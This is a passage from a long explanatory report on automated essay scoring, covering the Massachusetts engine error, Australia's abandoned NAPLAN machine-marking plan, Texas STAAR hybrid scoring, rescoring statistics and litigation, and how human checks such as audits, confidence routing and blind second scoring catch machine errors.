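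The known errors affected only 0.2% of the essays. Even when an engine is working properly, a careful rater would probably disagree with far more of its scores than that, usually by a point. Those ordinary errors don't make the news, and nobody rescores the essays unless a school complains. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that rescoring requests from Texas schools nearly tripled in 2026. The Lowell case was different because one of the errors was so large that a teacher could see it at once.

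People were already scoring 10% of the essays as a check. If they chose those essays at random, they would have read about 140 of the 1,400, but it was a classroom teacher who raised the alarm. Crocker-Roberge thought that 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results.

Someone who could see both the essay and the score had to catch the fault in time, because the state gives districts a limited period to report errors. In one of its schedules, Massachusetts DESE accepts reports from August 6 to 11 and refuses later ones, although Lowell's report in July 2025 was also in time.

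From 2027, this kind of discovery may become harder for teachers of younger children. Massachusetts plans to replace essays in grades 3 to 5 with answers of one or two paragraphs, according to DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, updated in November 2026. The engine will help to score these too. DESE releases individual students' essays but will not release these shorter answers, so teachers may have nothing to compare with a suspicious score.

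### Australia's abandoned plan

Massachusetts had tested its engine before relying on it. In a report to the state's education board, Massachusetts DESE (2019) describes a pilot on one essay question from 2017. In a larger trial, the engine then rescored nearly 400,000 responses from the 2018 tests. Both trials came after students had received their results, so a mistake could not have harmed them. In the pilot, DESE found very high agreement between the engine and expert scorers.

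Australia also had favourable trial results, but its ministers decided against machine scoring. An authority called ACARA runs NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy test for students in years 3, 5, 7 and 9. In about 2015 it announced a plan to have computers mark the writing test as NAPLAN moved online.

ACARA gave four companies about 1,000 marked scripts each to train their engines. iTnews' *NAPLAN authority finds software can mark exams as well as teachers* reports that, on average, the engines' marks differed from those of human markers by no more than the human markers differed from each other. The four engines worked in different ways, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one product. ACARA's chief executive, Robert Randall, told The Educator that parents and teachers would get results within two weeks, early enough for teachers to use them. People would still train the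 engine, mark a sample of scripts and deal with the difficult ones.

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, campaigned against the plan with a report by Les Perelman. The union said Perelman had warned that computers could detect only "low grade attributes of writing". Its acting president, Gary Zadkovich, also complained that nobody had consulted parents, teachers or principals. The Armidale Express reported a reply from a defender of ACARA's research, who said that Perelman and the union were known critics of automated marking. This is true but doesn't answer Perelman's objection, since ACARA's trial only compared marks.

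To reassure doubters, ACARA offered to have both a person and a computer mark every NAPLAN essay in 2018, according to an ABC News fact check. But in December 2017 the Education Council, made up of Australia's federal, state and territory education ministers, decided that computers would not mark NAPLAN writing. The public learned of the decision early the next year. The Educator reported in *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped* that the New South Wales minister, Rob Stokes, had already ruled out computer marking in his state's schools.

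iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reports that the ministers did not rule out bringing the plan back. In their statement, which the union magazine IEU printed at length, they said that further research would inform any new decision. But the double marking they cancelled would have produced some of the best research available, with a human mark and a machine mark for every script in a national test. They could have collected the machine marks without reporting them, as Massachusetts did.

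The two cases don't settle whether machine scoring is a good idea. Massachusetts corrected a fault that affected a small share of scores. Australia avoided that risk but gave up faster results. Neither government could have used its agreement figures to predict how often an engine would break down in use, because a fault like the one in 2025 might not appear in a trial.

### Classroom graders

A teacher can start using an AI grader without a pilot study or a vote by ministers. A mistake usually matters less than on a state test, because the teacher knows the student and can change the score. Grading tools are meant to save teachers hours of reading, but a teacher who reads every essay closely enough to catch the mistakes doesn't save much time.

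Independent tests of these products are small. Education Week (2025), for example, asked two teachers and ChatGPT to grade one seventh grader's persuasive essay on the same criteria for organisation, clarity and mechanics. Teachers can see from one essay how such a tool grades, but not how often its grades are reliable.

In *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*, Feathers ran 100 essays from the PERSUADE collection through two classroom graders, including Writable. The tools often disagreed with the human raters and with each other, so a student's grade could depend on which product the school had bought.

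That result is worrying, especially if the tools' training data included these public essays. But the raters scored the essays under PERSUADE's rubric, and a tool might do better with a teacher's own assignment and criteria. A hundred essays are also far too few to compare groups of students, so a school that wanted to know whether a tool scored its English learners more harshly would have to test that itself.

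Averaging classroom grades over a year reduces random error but not consistent bias. Suppose an automated grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, and it also scores one student's style of writing 2 points too low. Over ten essays, the standard deviation of the random error in the student's average falls to about 1.6 points, but the 2-point bias remains. A teacher who checked only one essay could easily mistake a loss of 2 points for an ordinary difference of opinion.

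## What happened when Texas gave most essay scoring to a machine?

Texas students in grades 3 to 8 and in high school English I and II write an essay and two shorter answers in the state's reading test, which is part of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since December 2023, a scoring engine has given most of these answers their final scores.

STAAR results count heavily towards the A-to-F grade that Texas gives every school and district, and the state can take control of schools from a district with persistently low grades. Dey and Edison (2026) report in *Schools persistently failing Texas standards risk state control* that at least five districts, including Austin, were moving towards sanctions in August 2026.

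### Why the state switched

Starting in 2022–23, Texas law capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points on each test, so students had to write far more. They wrote about 15.8 million answers across the 2024 STAAR tests, and the state had 21 days after each test to report the scores. These figures come from the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' ruling in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

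The state's education agency estimated that hand-scoring everything would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. That is roughly $1.30 to $1.70 for each answer the machine scores. In The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026), the agency says it hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

The agency objects to calling the engine AI, because it isn't a chatbot and doesn't learn from one response to the next. Walter Stroup, a former education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that it is still machine learning. Both descriptions are accurate, since the engine learns from human-scored answers before it scores new ones.

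### How the hybrid system works

When people score a STAAR essay, two raters each give it 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions (grammar, spelling and so on). The reported score for each trait is the sum of their scores, so it runs from 0 to 6 for ideas and 0 to 4 for conventions. If the raters differ by more than a point on either trait, an expert rescores that trait and the expert's score counts double.

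The engine, from a company called Cambium Assessment, imitates this arrangement. For each trait, one model predicts the first rater's score and another predicts the second rater's. The engine then works out the most likely total. Suppose the first model gives an essay's ideas a 70% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 2, and the second model gives a 40% chance of a 1 and a 60% chance of a 2:

- total of 2: 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%
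- total of 3: (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 54%
- total of 4: 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%

The essay gets a 3 out of 6 for ideas.

Some essays never get that far. The engine automatically gives a zero to any essay that is blank, has eight words or fewer, is mostly in Spanish, repeats the same text over and over, consists of a refusal such as "I don't know", or copies at least 80% of its text from the reading passage or the question. No person looks at these essays unless somebody later asks for a rescore. (Students who take the separate Spanish version of STAAR have all their answers scored by people.)

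People score three kinds of response:

- a random sample of about 10%, to check the engine;
- responses that look unusual, for example because they use many words that weren't in the training essays;
- responses on which the engine has low confidence. A separate formula estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human one, and the lowest tenth go to people.

When human raters score a response, they do so from scratch, without seeing the engine's score, and their score replaces the machine's. News reports often say that people review or double-check a quarter of the scores, which is misleading.

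Cambium first trains the engine on answers from earlier trials of the questions. It then retrains the engine on answers from the current test that people have already scored, and the new version rescores everything. The agency calls this retraining "in-window", but in 2024 it happened a few days after testing closed. A response goes to a person if either version flags it, so confidence routing covers more than a tenth of responses.

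The table shows what happened to the 9,690,388 reading-test responses from spring 2024, using figures from the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

| | Short answers (6.5 million) | Essays (3.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Human score: random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Human score: unusual response | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Human score: low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
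| Automatic zero | about 2% | about 10% |
| Score from the engine's models | about 70% | about 61% |

Altogether, 71.8% of responses kept a machine score. (The agency's summary gives 72.2% in one place, but 71.8% matches the counts.) About 320,000 essays got an automatic zero. The rate was highest in grade 3, at nearly 16%, mostly because the essays were too short.

The agency's public explanations don't fully match this. Its *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter to school districts dated March 1, 2024, says that very short, repetitive, copied and foreign-language responses go to human scorers. On the April 2024 tests, all four kinds automatically got a zero instead.

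### The state's study of spring 2024

The same study compares the engine with human raters. Each range in the table runs from the lowest figure for any question or trait to the highest.

| Responses | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, random check | 49–61% | 0.81–0.92 |
| Essays, low confidence | 27–50% | 0.38–0.76 |
| Short answers, random check | 72–98% | 0.74–0.96 |
| Short answers, low confidence | 56–95% | 0.44–0.89 |

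The engine's exact agreement of 49% with human scores is probably about what a second pair of human raters would achieve. Exact agreement is harder to reach because the reported essay score is the sum of two raters' scores. Two individual raters gave the same trait score about two-thirds of the time. If their disagreements were independent and never more than a point, a new pair of raters would match the first pair's total only about half the time. Depending on the essay and the trait, between 7% and 13% of the engine's scores were more than a point from the human score.

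Confidence routing picks out the hard cases. On low-confidence English I essays, the engine's conventions scores averaged 1.83 out of 4 and the human scores averaged 2.27, so without routing those students would have lost almost half a point on average. Human raters also agreed with each other less often on these essays, so sending an essay to a person doesn't guarantee a dependable score.

Agreement should have been somewhat higher for essays that kept their machine scores than for the random sample, because the sample includes low-confidence essays. By a rough calculation, exact agreement on ideas was about 58% for the essays that the engine scored alone, compared with 54% for the whole sample.

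The study has some weaknesses as a test of the engine. Cambium judged its own product against the pass marks. The comparison leaves out the automatic zeros, so it can't show whether any of those were unfair. Some of the randomly checked responses had helped to retrain the engine, which would make its results look better. This matters little for essays, because the engine did about equally well on essays held back from training. However, the agency says the data for retraining came mostly from responses on which both raters agreed, so the held-back responses may have been easier to score than average.

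#### Results for groups of students

Averaged across questions, the difference between machine and human scores was within 0.05 standard deviations of zero for every group in the study: girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from low-income families and English learners. For English learners, the difference on essays was +0.04 for ideas and +0.01 for conventions. (The differences here are the machine score minus the human score, so a negative number means the machine was harsher. The agency subtracts in the opposite order.)

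These results are good, and better than many of those for other engines. But the agency judged each group by a limit of 0.15, which is meant for all students together. The usual limit for a single group is 0.10. Differences on some single questions were also larger than the averages. On the grade 3 essay, the engine's conventions scores were 0.15 below the human scores for white students and 0.08 below for Latino students and English learners. On the English I essay, the difference was −0.13 for white students and −0.04 for English learners. The 0.10 limit would have flagged white students' scores on both essays, where the engine was harsher on them than on English learners.

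The engine's scoring of one question, a grade 10 short answer, failed the agency's own standard when the responses came from English learners. Two raters agreed on 83.6% of those responses, while the engine agreed with the human score on 77.8%. Its scoring of boys' responses to the same question also failed the standard, but narrowly.

The agency's published figures have two serious omissions: students with disabilities, and Asian American students, whom some other engines score differently from human raters.

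### The jump in zeros

The engine's first official use, in December 2023, hurt public confidence. About 8 in 10 written responses on the English II test got a zero, according to the teachers' union Texas AFT. About a quarter got a zero the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. State officials replied that many students who take the test in the autumn have already failed it once.

Districts had little chance to check the scores. In a March 2024 letter, the agency said they could book an appointment to see essays that had scored zero, but they couldn't discuss the scoring or request a rescore at the appointment. The agency said it might need to reuse the questions.

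The spring 2024 results offer some support for the state's explanation. On all eight essays in the random check, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than human raters did, including 21% versus 23% for English II. Adding the automatic zeros raises the engine's English II total to roughly 28%, close to the quarter that human raters gave a year earlier. If the engine generally tended to give zeros, the same pattern should have appeared again in the spring.

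The version used in December may still have been less accurate. Comparing its results with those from an earlier December test scored by people would be more informative, because both tests would include many students retaking the test. Having people rescore a random sample of the December essays would also be more informative.

### The lawsuit

In August 2024, five districts sued the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, to stop the release of that year's A–F grades. Another 28 joined them. One of their complaints about the grading system was that machine scoring had made the test results unreliable. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the districts blamed machine scoring for low reading scores. A trial court sided with them and blocked the grades.

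The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision on July 3, 2025, and dismissed the case against Morath. As a state official, Morath was immune from the suit unless he had exceeded his legal authority. The court found that he hadn't, because state law doesn't say whether people or machines must score STAAR, and an independent panel of experts had approved the test as the law requires.

The evidence was also one-sided. Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing expert who advises Texas, testified that the engine did better than a second human reader would. The districts offered no expert testimony. Their witnesses were school administrators who described results that surprised them, such as a drop of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science. The court pointed to the pandemic as another possible cause, since those children had been in first grade when schools closed.

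The districts lost, but the court did not find that the engine scores essays correctly. It said that judges may decide whether the A–F system is legal, but not whether it is "wise or fair". The districts had asked for data on rescoring and essay scores, broken down by type of student. The majority thought the request too broad, though a partly dissenting judge would have allowed some further evidence-gathering.

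The grades for both 2024 and 2025 came out in August 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Two days earlier, the same appeals court had dismissed a related petition as moot because the main case was over (*In Re IDEA Public Schools v. the State of Texas*, 2025).

### Dallas, Arlington and the rescoring requests

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the response. The fee was $50 in 2025, and the state waives it if the score rises. Rescoring can't lower a score.

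| | Requests | Share that went up |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | over 4,600 | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Arlington, 2025 | 4,370 | 25% in grades 3–8, 16% in high school |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | about 37% |
| Texas, 2025 | about 21,600 | 28% |
| Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | about 21% |

The Dallas and Alpine figures and the 2025 Texas result come from the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), which was published before the state had finished that year's reviews. The Arlington figures, also incomplete, come from the Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026).

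Menchaca reports 2,758 requests statewide for spring 2024, fewer than Dallas says it made by itself that year. The state's figure covers only that spring's reading tests, and Dallas may have counted other tests or individual answers. This discrepancy makes the growth since 2024 hard to measure exactly.

Corrections can matter a great deal to individual students. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing English to passing. As a result, one could stay in a basketball class, and another had room for an extra advanced course.

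### What a higher score can prove

The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, called two years of such results "a pattern". Arlington's superintendent, Matt Smith, said that a quarter of the submitted tests in grades 3 to 8 should have received a higher score. Their frustration is understandable, but most of these figures are about what we would expect from an unbiased engine.

In the state's random check, human and machine scores for ideas differed on about 46% of essays. The average scores were nearly equal, so the human score was higher in about half of those cases. Because rescoring can't lower a score, ordinary disagreement between human and machine can only raise scores. If a district sent in essays chosen at random, about 23% would gain points for ideas, and another 23% would keep the machine's score despite a lower human score.

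Districts also choose selectively, sending in the essays that look most underscored or fall just below a pass mark, as an agency official pointed out in a letter to Alpine's superintendent. This should push the share of increases well above 23% for essays. The share should be lower for short answers, on which raters and the engine agree more often. The share of requests that succeeded fell from 28% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, perhaps because districts sent in their strongest cases first.

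Human scores also change when another person looks at them. Of the more than 13,300 scores that went up in 2026, machines had given 58% and people had given 42%. If people scored 28% of responses that year, as in 2024, a human-scored response was nearly twice as likely as a machine-scored one to end up with a higher score:

(42 ÷ 28) ÷ (58 ÷ 72) = 1.9

The figures show that rescoring uncovers human errors as well as machine errors. They don't show that people score worse than the engine, because people get the borderline and unusual responses, whose scores are most likely to change on a second reading. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many of the 64,489 requests concerned human scores and how many concerned machine scores.

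The court also said that a rescore can show whether a machine and a person agree, but not which is right. That is true of a single essay, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore thousands of rescores, because a consistent difference between machine and human scores on a properly chosen sample would be evidence of bias.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts across Texas submitted for rescoring. In Dallas, they rose on 85% of roughly 450 tests, and nearly 40% of the students gained at least four points out of ten. Gains that large should be rare, because in the 2024 random check only about 7% of machine scores for the third-grade essay were more than a point from the human score on each trait. Dallas may have been good at finding the worst errors, or some of the essays may have been automatic zeros, which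 could gain many points at once if the zero was wrong. The state could test the second explanation by reporting how many of the corrected essays had been automatic zeros.

Over 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!, so about 0.4% of them had a score corrected upward. That is not the engine's error rate, because nobody requested a rescore of most responses. The state's random check is much better evidence of how the engine performs on ordinary essays. It would be better still if outside researchers ran it, included the automatic zeros and published the results every year.

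### Effects on school ratings

Rescoring can change a school's grade as well as a student's. Arlington requested rescoring in June 2025, but a problem at the agency kept the new scores out of the grades published in August. The district said that five schools had received lower grades than they deserved, and it appealed. In December, 38 of its schools received higher accountability scores, and some moved up a letter grade, according to The Austin Chronicle.

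Appeals can correct real mistakes, but they can also make comparisons between schools less fair. Because scores can't fall on appeal, a district that sends in many tests will tend to end up with higher results than an identical district that sends in none. At $50 each, Arlington's 4,370 requests would have cost $218,500 if none had succeeded. The unsuccessful requests across Texas in 2026 would have cost about $2.6 million at that rate, more than a quarter of what the state said it saved by using the engine. Ben Jones, the Thomas Jefferson principal, doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a rescore.

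Michelle Rinehart, Alpine's superintendent, complained that the A–F system does not account for the margin of error in the scores. This criticism would apply equally if people scored every essay, because chance differences between human scorers can also leave a school just below the cut-off for a higher grade.

Another set of corrections came in September 2026, when about 27,200 students got extra credit on the reading test after the agency's annual review of its results, and nine schools and five districts received higher A-F grades. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that the affected questions asked students to type a number, a word or a phrase, and that the scoring engine had not scored any of the answers. The review helped about twice as many students as that year's rescoring requests did.

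In July 2025, Texas lawmakers were debating a replacement for STAAR and a separate bill to ban AI from scoring the written answers. That September, the state enacted House Bill 8, which replaces STAAR with three shorter tests a year, starting in 2027–28. The engine was still scoring STAAR in spring 2026.

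## Do human checks catch the machine's errors?

A testing programme can have people rescore essays on request, score every essay alongside the machine, or audit a random sample. It can also use confidence routing, which sends people the essays whose machine scores are least certain. In classrooms, a teacher usually approves or changes each suggested score. How many errors a check catches depends on which essays people read and whether they see the machine's score before choosing their own.

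### An example with 10,000 essays

Suppose an engine scores 10,000 essays and gets 500 of them (5%) seriously wrong, meaning at least two points away from the score a panel of experts would agree on. Half of these scores are too high and half are too low. Suppose also, for now, that anyone who reads an essay without seeing the machine's score scores it correctly.

The table uses three more invented assumptions. First, the 1,000 essays with the lowest confidence include 300 of the 500 errors. Second, teachers who see a wrong suggested score correct it half the time. Third, one in five students whose scores are too low asks for a rescore, and so do 150 students whose scores are right.

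| Design | Essays people read | Wrong scores corrected | Wrong scores left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 450 |
| Confidence routing of 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 200 |
| Teacher approves every score | 10,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Rescoring on request | 200 | 50 | 450 |
| A person also scores every essay | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |

The random audit corrects few scores because 95% of the essays it covers already have the right score. But it gives a fair estimate of how often the engine scores an essay wrongly, usually between 3.7% and 6.3% in this example.

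Confidence routing corrects six times as many scores as random checking for the same amount of reading, but it gives a poor estimate of the overall error rate. People would find wrong scores on 30% of the essays they read, and applying that rate to all 10,000 essays would give an estimate of 3,000 wrong scores instead of the actual 500. They would also miss the 200 wrong scores among the 9,000 essays they didn't read. If they read a random 500 of those essays, they would find about 11 wrong scores, enough to estimate that between 1% and 3.5% of the 9,000 are wrongly scored.

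### What a random audit can detect

An audit can reveal a problem without showing which students it affects. After the audit in the example, the programme knows that about 450 students still have wrong scores, but not who they are. Ofqual asks whether people would have to re-mark every response if a sample turned up an inappropriate mark that nobody could explain. A programme would do well to decide this before it sees the audit results, while a full rescore is still hypothetical.

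Rare faults are easy to miss if the programme looks only at averages. If the 10% check in Massachusetts included about 140 of the faulty scores from 2025, and these were two points too low on average, they would have lowered the sample's average by less than 0.004 points. To find the faults, the programme would have had to look at individual essays whose human and machine scores differed widely.

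A small shift in one group's scores is harder to find, because it may not produce any large differences. The number of essays needed from the group is roughly:

essays needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the machine–human differences ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Suppose the differences between machine and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 human standard deviations, as in the earlier example of small groups. The last column assumes that the group wrote 4% of the essays.

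| Shift in the group's scores (SDs) | Essays needed from the group | Size of a purely random audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 71 | 1,800 |
| 0.10 | 283 | 7,100 |
| 0.05 | 1,129 | 28,200 |

If a group wrote 400 of 10,000 essays, a random 10% audit would include only about 40 of them and would have less than a one in five chance of detecting a shift of 0.10, the usual limit. The programme could instead have people read 283 of the group's essays, which takes far less work than auditing 7,100 essays at random to get about as many of them.

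Large programmes have less trouble checking enough essays from small groups. Texas's random check in spring 2024 covered about 290,000 essays, so even a group that wrote one essay in a thousand would have contributed about 290. But those essays were spread over eight questions, and an engine can be fair on one question and unfair on another.

### Errors the engine is sure about

Sending essays to human raters when the engine's confidence is low works if those are the essays it is likely to score wrongly. In Texas, low-confidence essays did prove harder to score. But the Texas Education Agency reports very high agreement between the engine and human raters on responses flagged for unusual vocabulary, so having people read those probably corrected few scores.

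Confidence might be low when an essay is on the border between two scores or unlike anything in the training set. But an engine that has learned to reward long, polished essays may score a memorised one with high confidence. Confidence may also be high when the engine applies a dialect penalty learned from its raters, because a human rater probably would give the same score. Routing by confidence would not send these essays to a person, and a person with the same bias wouldn't correct the score anyway.

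LLMs make routing harder because, as Plasencia-Calaña notes, they typically don't provide a clear or calibrated measure of confidence. (If confidence is calibrated, about 90% of the scores given with 90% confidence are right.) A programme could score each essay several times and send people the ones whose scores vary, but a model can be consistently wrong, as Gemini was when it repeatedly scored British university essays too close to the middle of the scale. Plasencia-Calaña found that both trained engines and LLMs had trouble with very high and very low scores, so a programme might want people to read essays near the ends of the scale regardless of the engine's confidence.

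Ofqual also raises a fairness problem. Students whose responses go to a person are in practice assessed on slightly different criteria from the rest. If the engine marks more harshly than the human raters, a student gains by writing a response the engine has trouble scoring, because that response then goes to a person. Ofqual therefore wants programmes to monitor whether routing works equally well for different groups of students.

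### A person and a machine on every essay

When ETS used e-rater only to check human scores on the GRE, a machine error could trigger an unnecessary second human reading. It couldn't directly change a mark, because ETS averaged the two human scores after a second reading. Ramineni and Williamson credit this design with protecting test takers from differences in how e-rater scored different groups.

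ETS also tested what would happen if the engine got worse. Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, added a bias to simulate training the engine on a less able group. The need for second readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the overall writing score went up, probably because more essays had two human ratings, and an average of two contains less random error than one.

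The check is there to catch human errors, so the example now has to allow for some. Suppose the first rater also gets 500 of the 10,000 essays seriously wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the machine's. Then:

- On about 475 essays, only the machine is wrong. A second person reads them, which costs money but does no harm.
- On another 475, only the first rater is wrong, and the disagreement exposes the error.
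- On about 25, both are wrong. The check misses those where they are wrong in the same direction.

Even when the check reveals a human error, averaging the two scores corrects only half of it. If the first rater gives a 2 to an essay that deserves a 4, and the second rater gives it a 4, the student gets a 3.

The bigger risk is that the human rater and the machine misjudge the same essays in the same direction. If both underrate the same 200 essays by the same amount, their scores agree and all 200 stand. On the GRE, e-rater probably overrated memorised essays, so if a human rater also overrated one, comparing the two scores might not have revealed the error.

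Machine errors can do more harm when the machine's score counts toward the reported score. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) presented ETS's case for combining human and machine scores instead of using the machine only as a check. It compared six ways of calculating the score on six samples of essays. Under the averaging rule that PrepScholar describes for the GRE, an engine that scores one group 0.4 points too high adds about 0.2 points to that group's reported scores, as long as most of the differences between human and machine scores are too small to trigger the check.

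### Shared and opposed biases

Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises a February 2026 study with Richard Patz and Mark Wilson. The study found that consistent bias, more than random inconsistency in the machine, was the main source of error in hybrid human and machine scoring. Combining the scores improved reliability most when the human and machine biases ran in opposite directions.

This follows from the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose each scorer has a bias of 0.3 points and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance of the random errors.

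| Scores used | Bias | Variance of random error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Average of two, same bias | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average of two, opposite biases | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Averaging the two scores halves the variance of the random error, but it removes bias only when one scorer is too harsh and the other too lenient. Opposite biases also produce larger disagreements, which a second reader can look into. A bias that both scorers share remains after averaging, and the second reader's check misses it because it doesn't make the scores differ more.

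Engines trained on human scores tend to pick up their raters' biases, so human checks may miss the resulting errors. Relying on human and machine biases to offset each other is also risky. They may cancel out for students as a whole but not for a particular group. If the raters are lenient and the machine is harsh, training that makes the raters less lenient will also let the machine's harshness affect the reported scores.

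Xiao and colleagues also found that estimates of students' ability became more stable when scorers had more responses in common. If each scorer reads a separate set of essays, it is hard to tell whether low scores come from a harsh scorer or weak essays. The real data in the study came from a maths assessment, so the size of the effects may differ for essays.

### Do markers follow the score they are shown?

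A teacher who approves suggested scores sees every essay, and so could in principle catch any error, including those the machine made with high confidence. But the suggested score may influence the teacher's judgement. Psychologists call the pull towards a number one has already seen "anchoring", and the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it "automation bias".

#### The Greek experiment

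Few experiments have studied automation bias in marking. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, describe theirs as the first to test whether teachers can spot and correct wrong grades labelled as coming from AI. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with five elements, each marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for teachers who saw work with four correct elements, which deserved an 8, and too generous for those who saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI system.

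The suggested grade was always 3 points away from the fair grade. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade, on average.

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too generous | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Goulas and colleagues emphasise that the gap for harsh grades was 22% larger with the AI label. That figure adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%, or 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For generous grades, the label made no significant difference.

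The distances in the table seem more important than the effect of the label. The teachers had a list of which elements were right and wrong, yet on average their grades were still about half as far from the fair grade as the suggested grade was, or further, regardless of who was said to have suggested it. The paper says that teachers corrected generous errors "equally well" under both labels, but they corrected them poorly under both.

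Anchoring probably explains much of this, and the researchers say the teachers anchored strongly on the suggested grade. But every teacher saw one, so the experiment can't show how they would have graded without it. Some may have given a weak student a few extra points out of kindness.

The researchers' explanation for the AI effect is also uncertain. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent, but teachers rated the human grader as more able in both the harsh and the generous cases. The researchers also asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen a grade.

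The AI label had a larger effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between subgroups are uncertain. The label influenced teachers even though they were, on average, sceptical of AI grading. Their mean willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5.

Marking an essay is much harder than adding up five answers. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that when the right score is unclear, teachers might rely more on the machine or might trust their own judgement more.

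#### Other evidence

Two registered experiments could fill some of these gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, teachers grade short pieces of work with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a brief explanation. This design includes the comparison missing from the Greek experiment. *Teacher Biases and AI* is designed to test whether access to AI reduces or increases differences in marks when only the student's name changes. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes one of the Greek study's authors as saying that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

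Pilot studies of grading software mostly report what teachers think. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers around Puget Sound in Washington State valued the written feedback but questioned the scores, and didn't treat the AI's output as final. These teachers were volunteers, and a teacher who says they question the AI's scores may still be influenced by them, giving a 3 where they would otherwise have given a 4. Lee and colleagues' prototype required an instructor's approval at every step, but their pilot didn't measure how many wrong scores the instructors caught.

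Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Unless people can correct this mistake, the researchers recommend giving each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. If that also holds for essays, it is a reason to assign each essay to a person or to the machine, rather than have people approve the machine's scores.

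In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, using suggestions from a model that was right 95% of the time. They tended to follow the suggestions and became more accurate. Following a machine's advice can be sensible when it is usually right, but human checks are meant to catch the cases where it is wrong. The overall gain in accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's errors the teachers caught.

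Warning people about AI errors may help them notice some. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who were told about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who weren't told. However, noticing that a machine makes errors is easier than finding each one.

#### Blind second scoring

The surest way to prevent anchoring is to hide the machine's score until the human rater has given their own, as Texas does with the responses it sends to human raters. Ofqual warns that people who review every AI mark may anchor on it or approve it uncritically, and says that marking in parallel with the machine avoids anchoring.

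Blind scoring takes as long as ordinary marking, so software companies prefer to sell systems that show teachers the machine's score first. Testing programmes already slip essays with agreed scores into raters' queues to check their marking. A school that wants the time savings could test its teachers in a similar way, by slipping in a few deliberately wrong machine scores and counting how many they approve.

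If a second machine checks the score, it should also work without seeing the first one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) found in 192,000 evaluations that an LLM's rating moved towards an earlier score when the information accompanying the work included that score.

### Who asks for a rescore?

Rescoring on request can catch errors even in scores the engine rated as high-confidence, because a student or teacher who knows the work may see that the score is wrong. But somebody has to see the essay, doubt the score, know the procedure and often pay a fee. Hardly anyone asks for a lower score, so in the example all 250 scores that were too high remain uncorrected. A bias of half a point against a whole group may also go unchallenged, because no single score looks obviously wrong.

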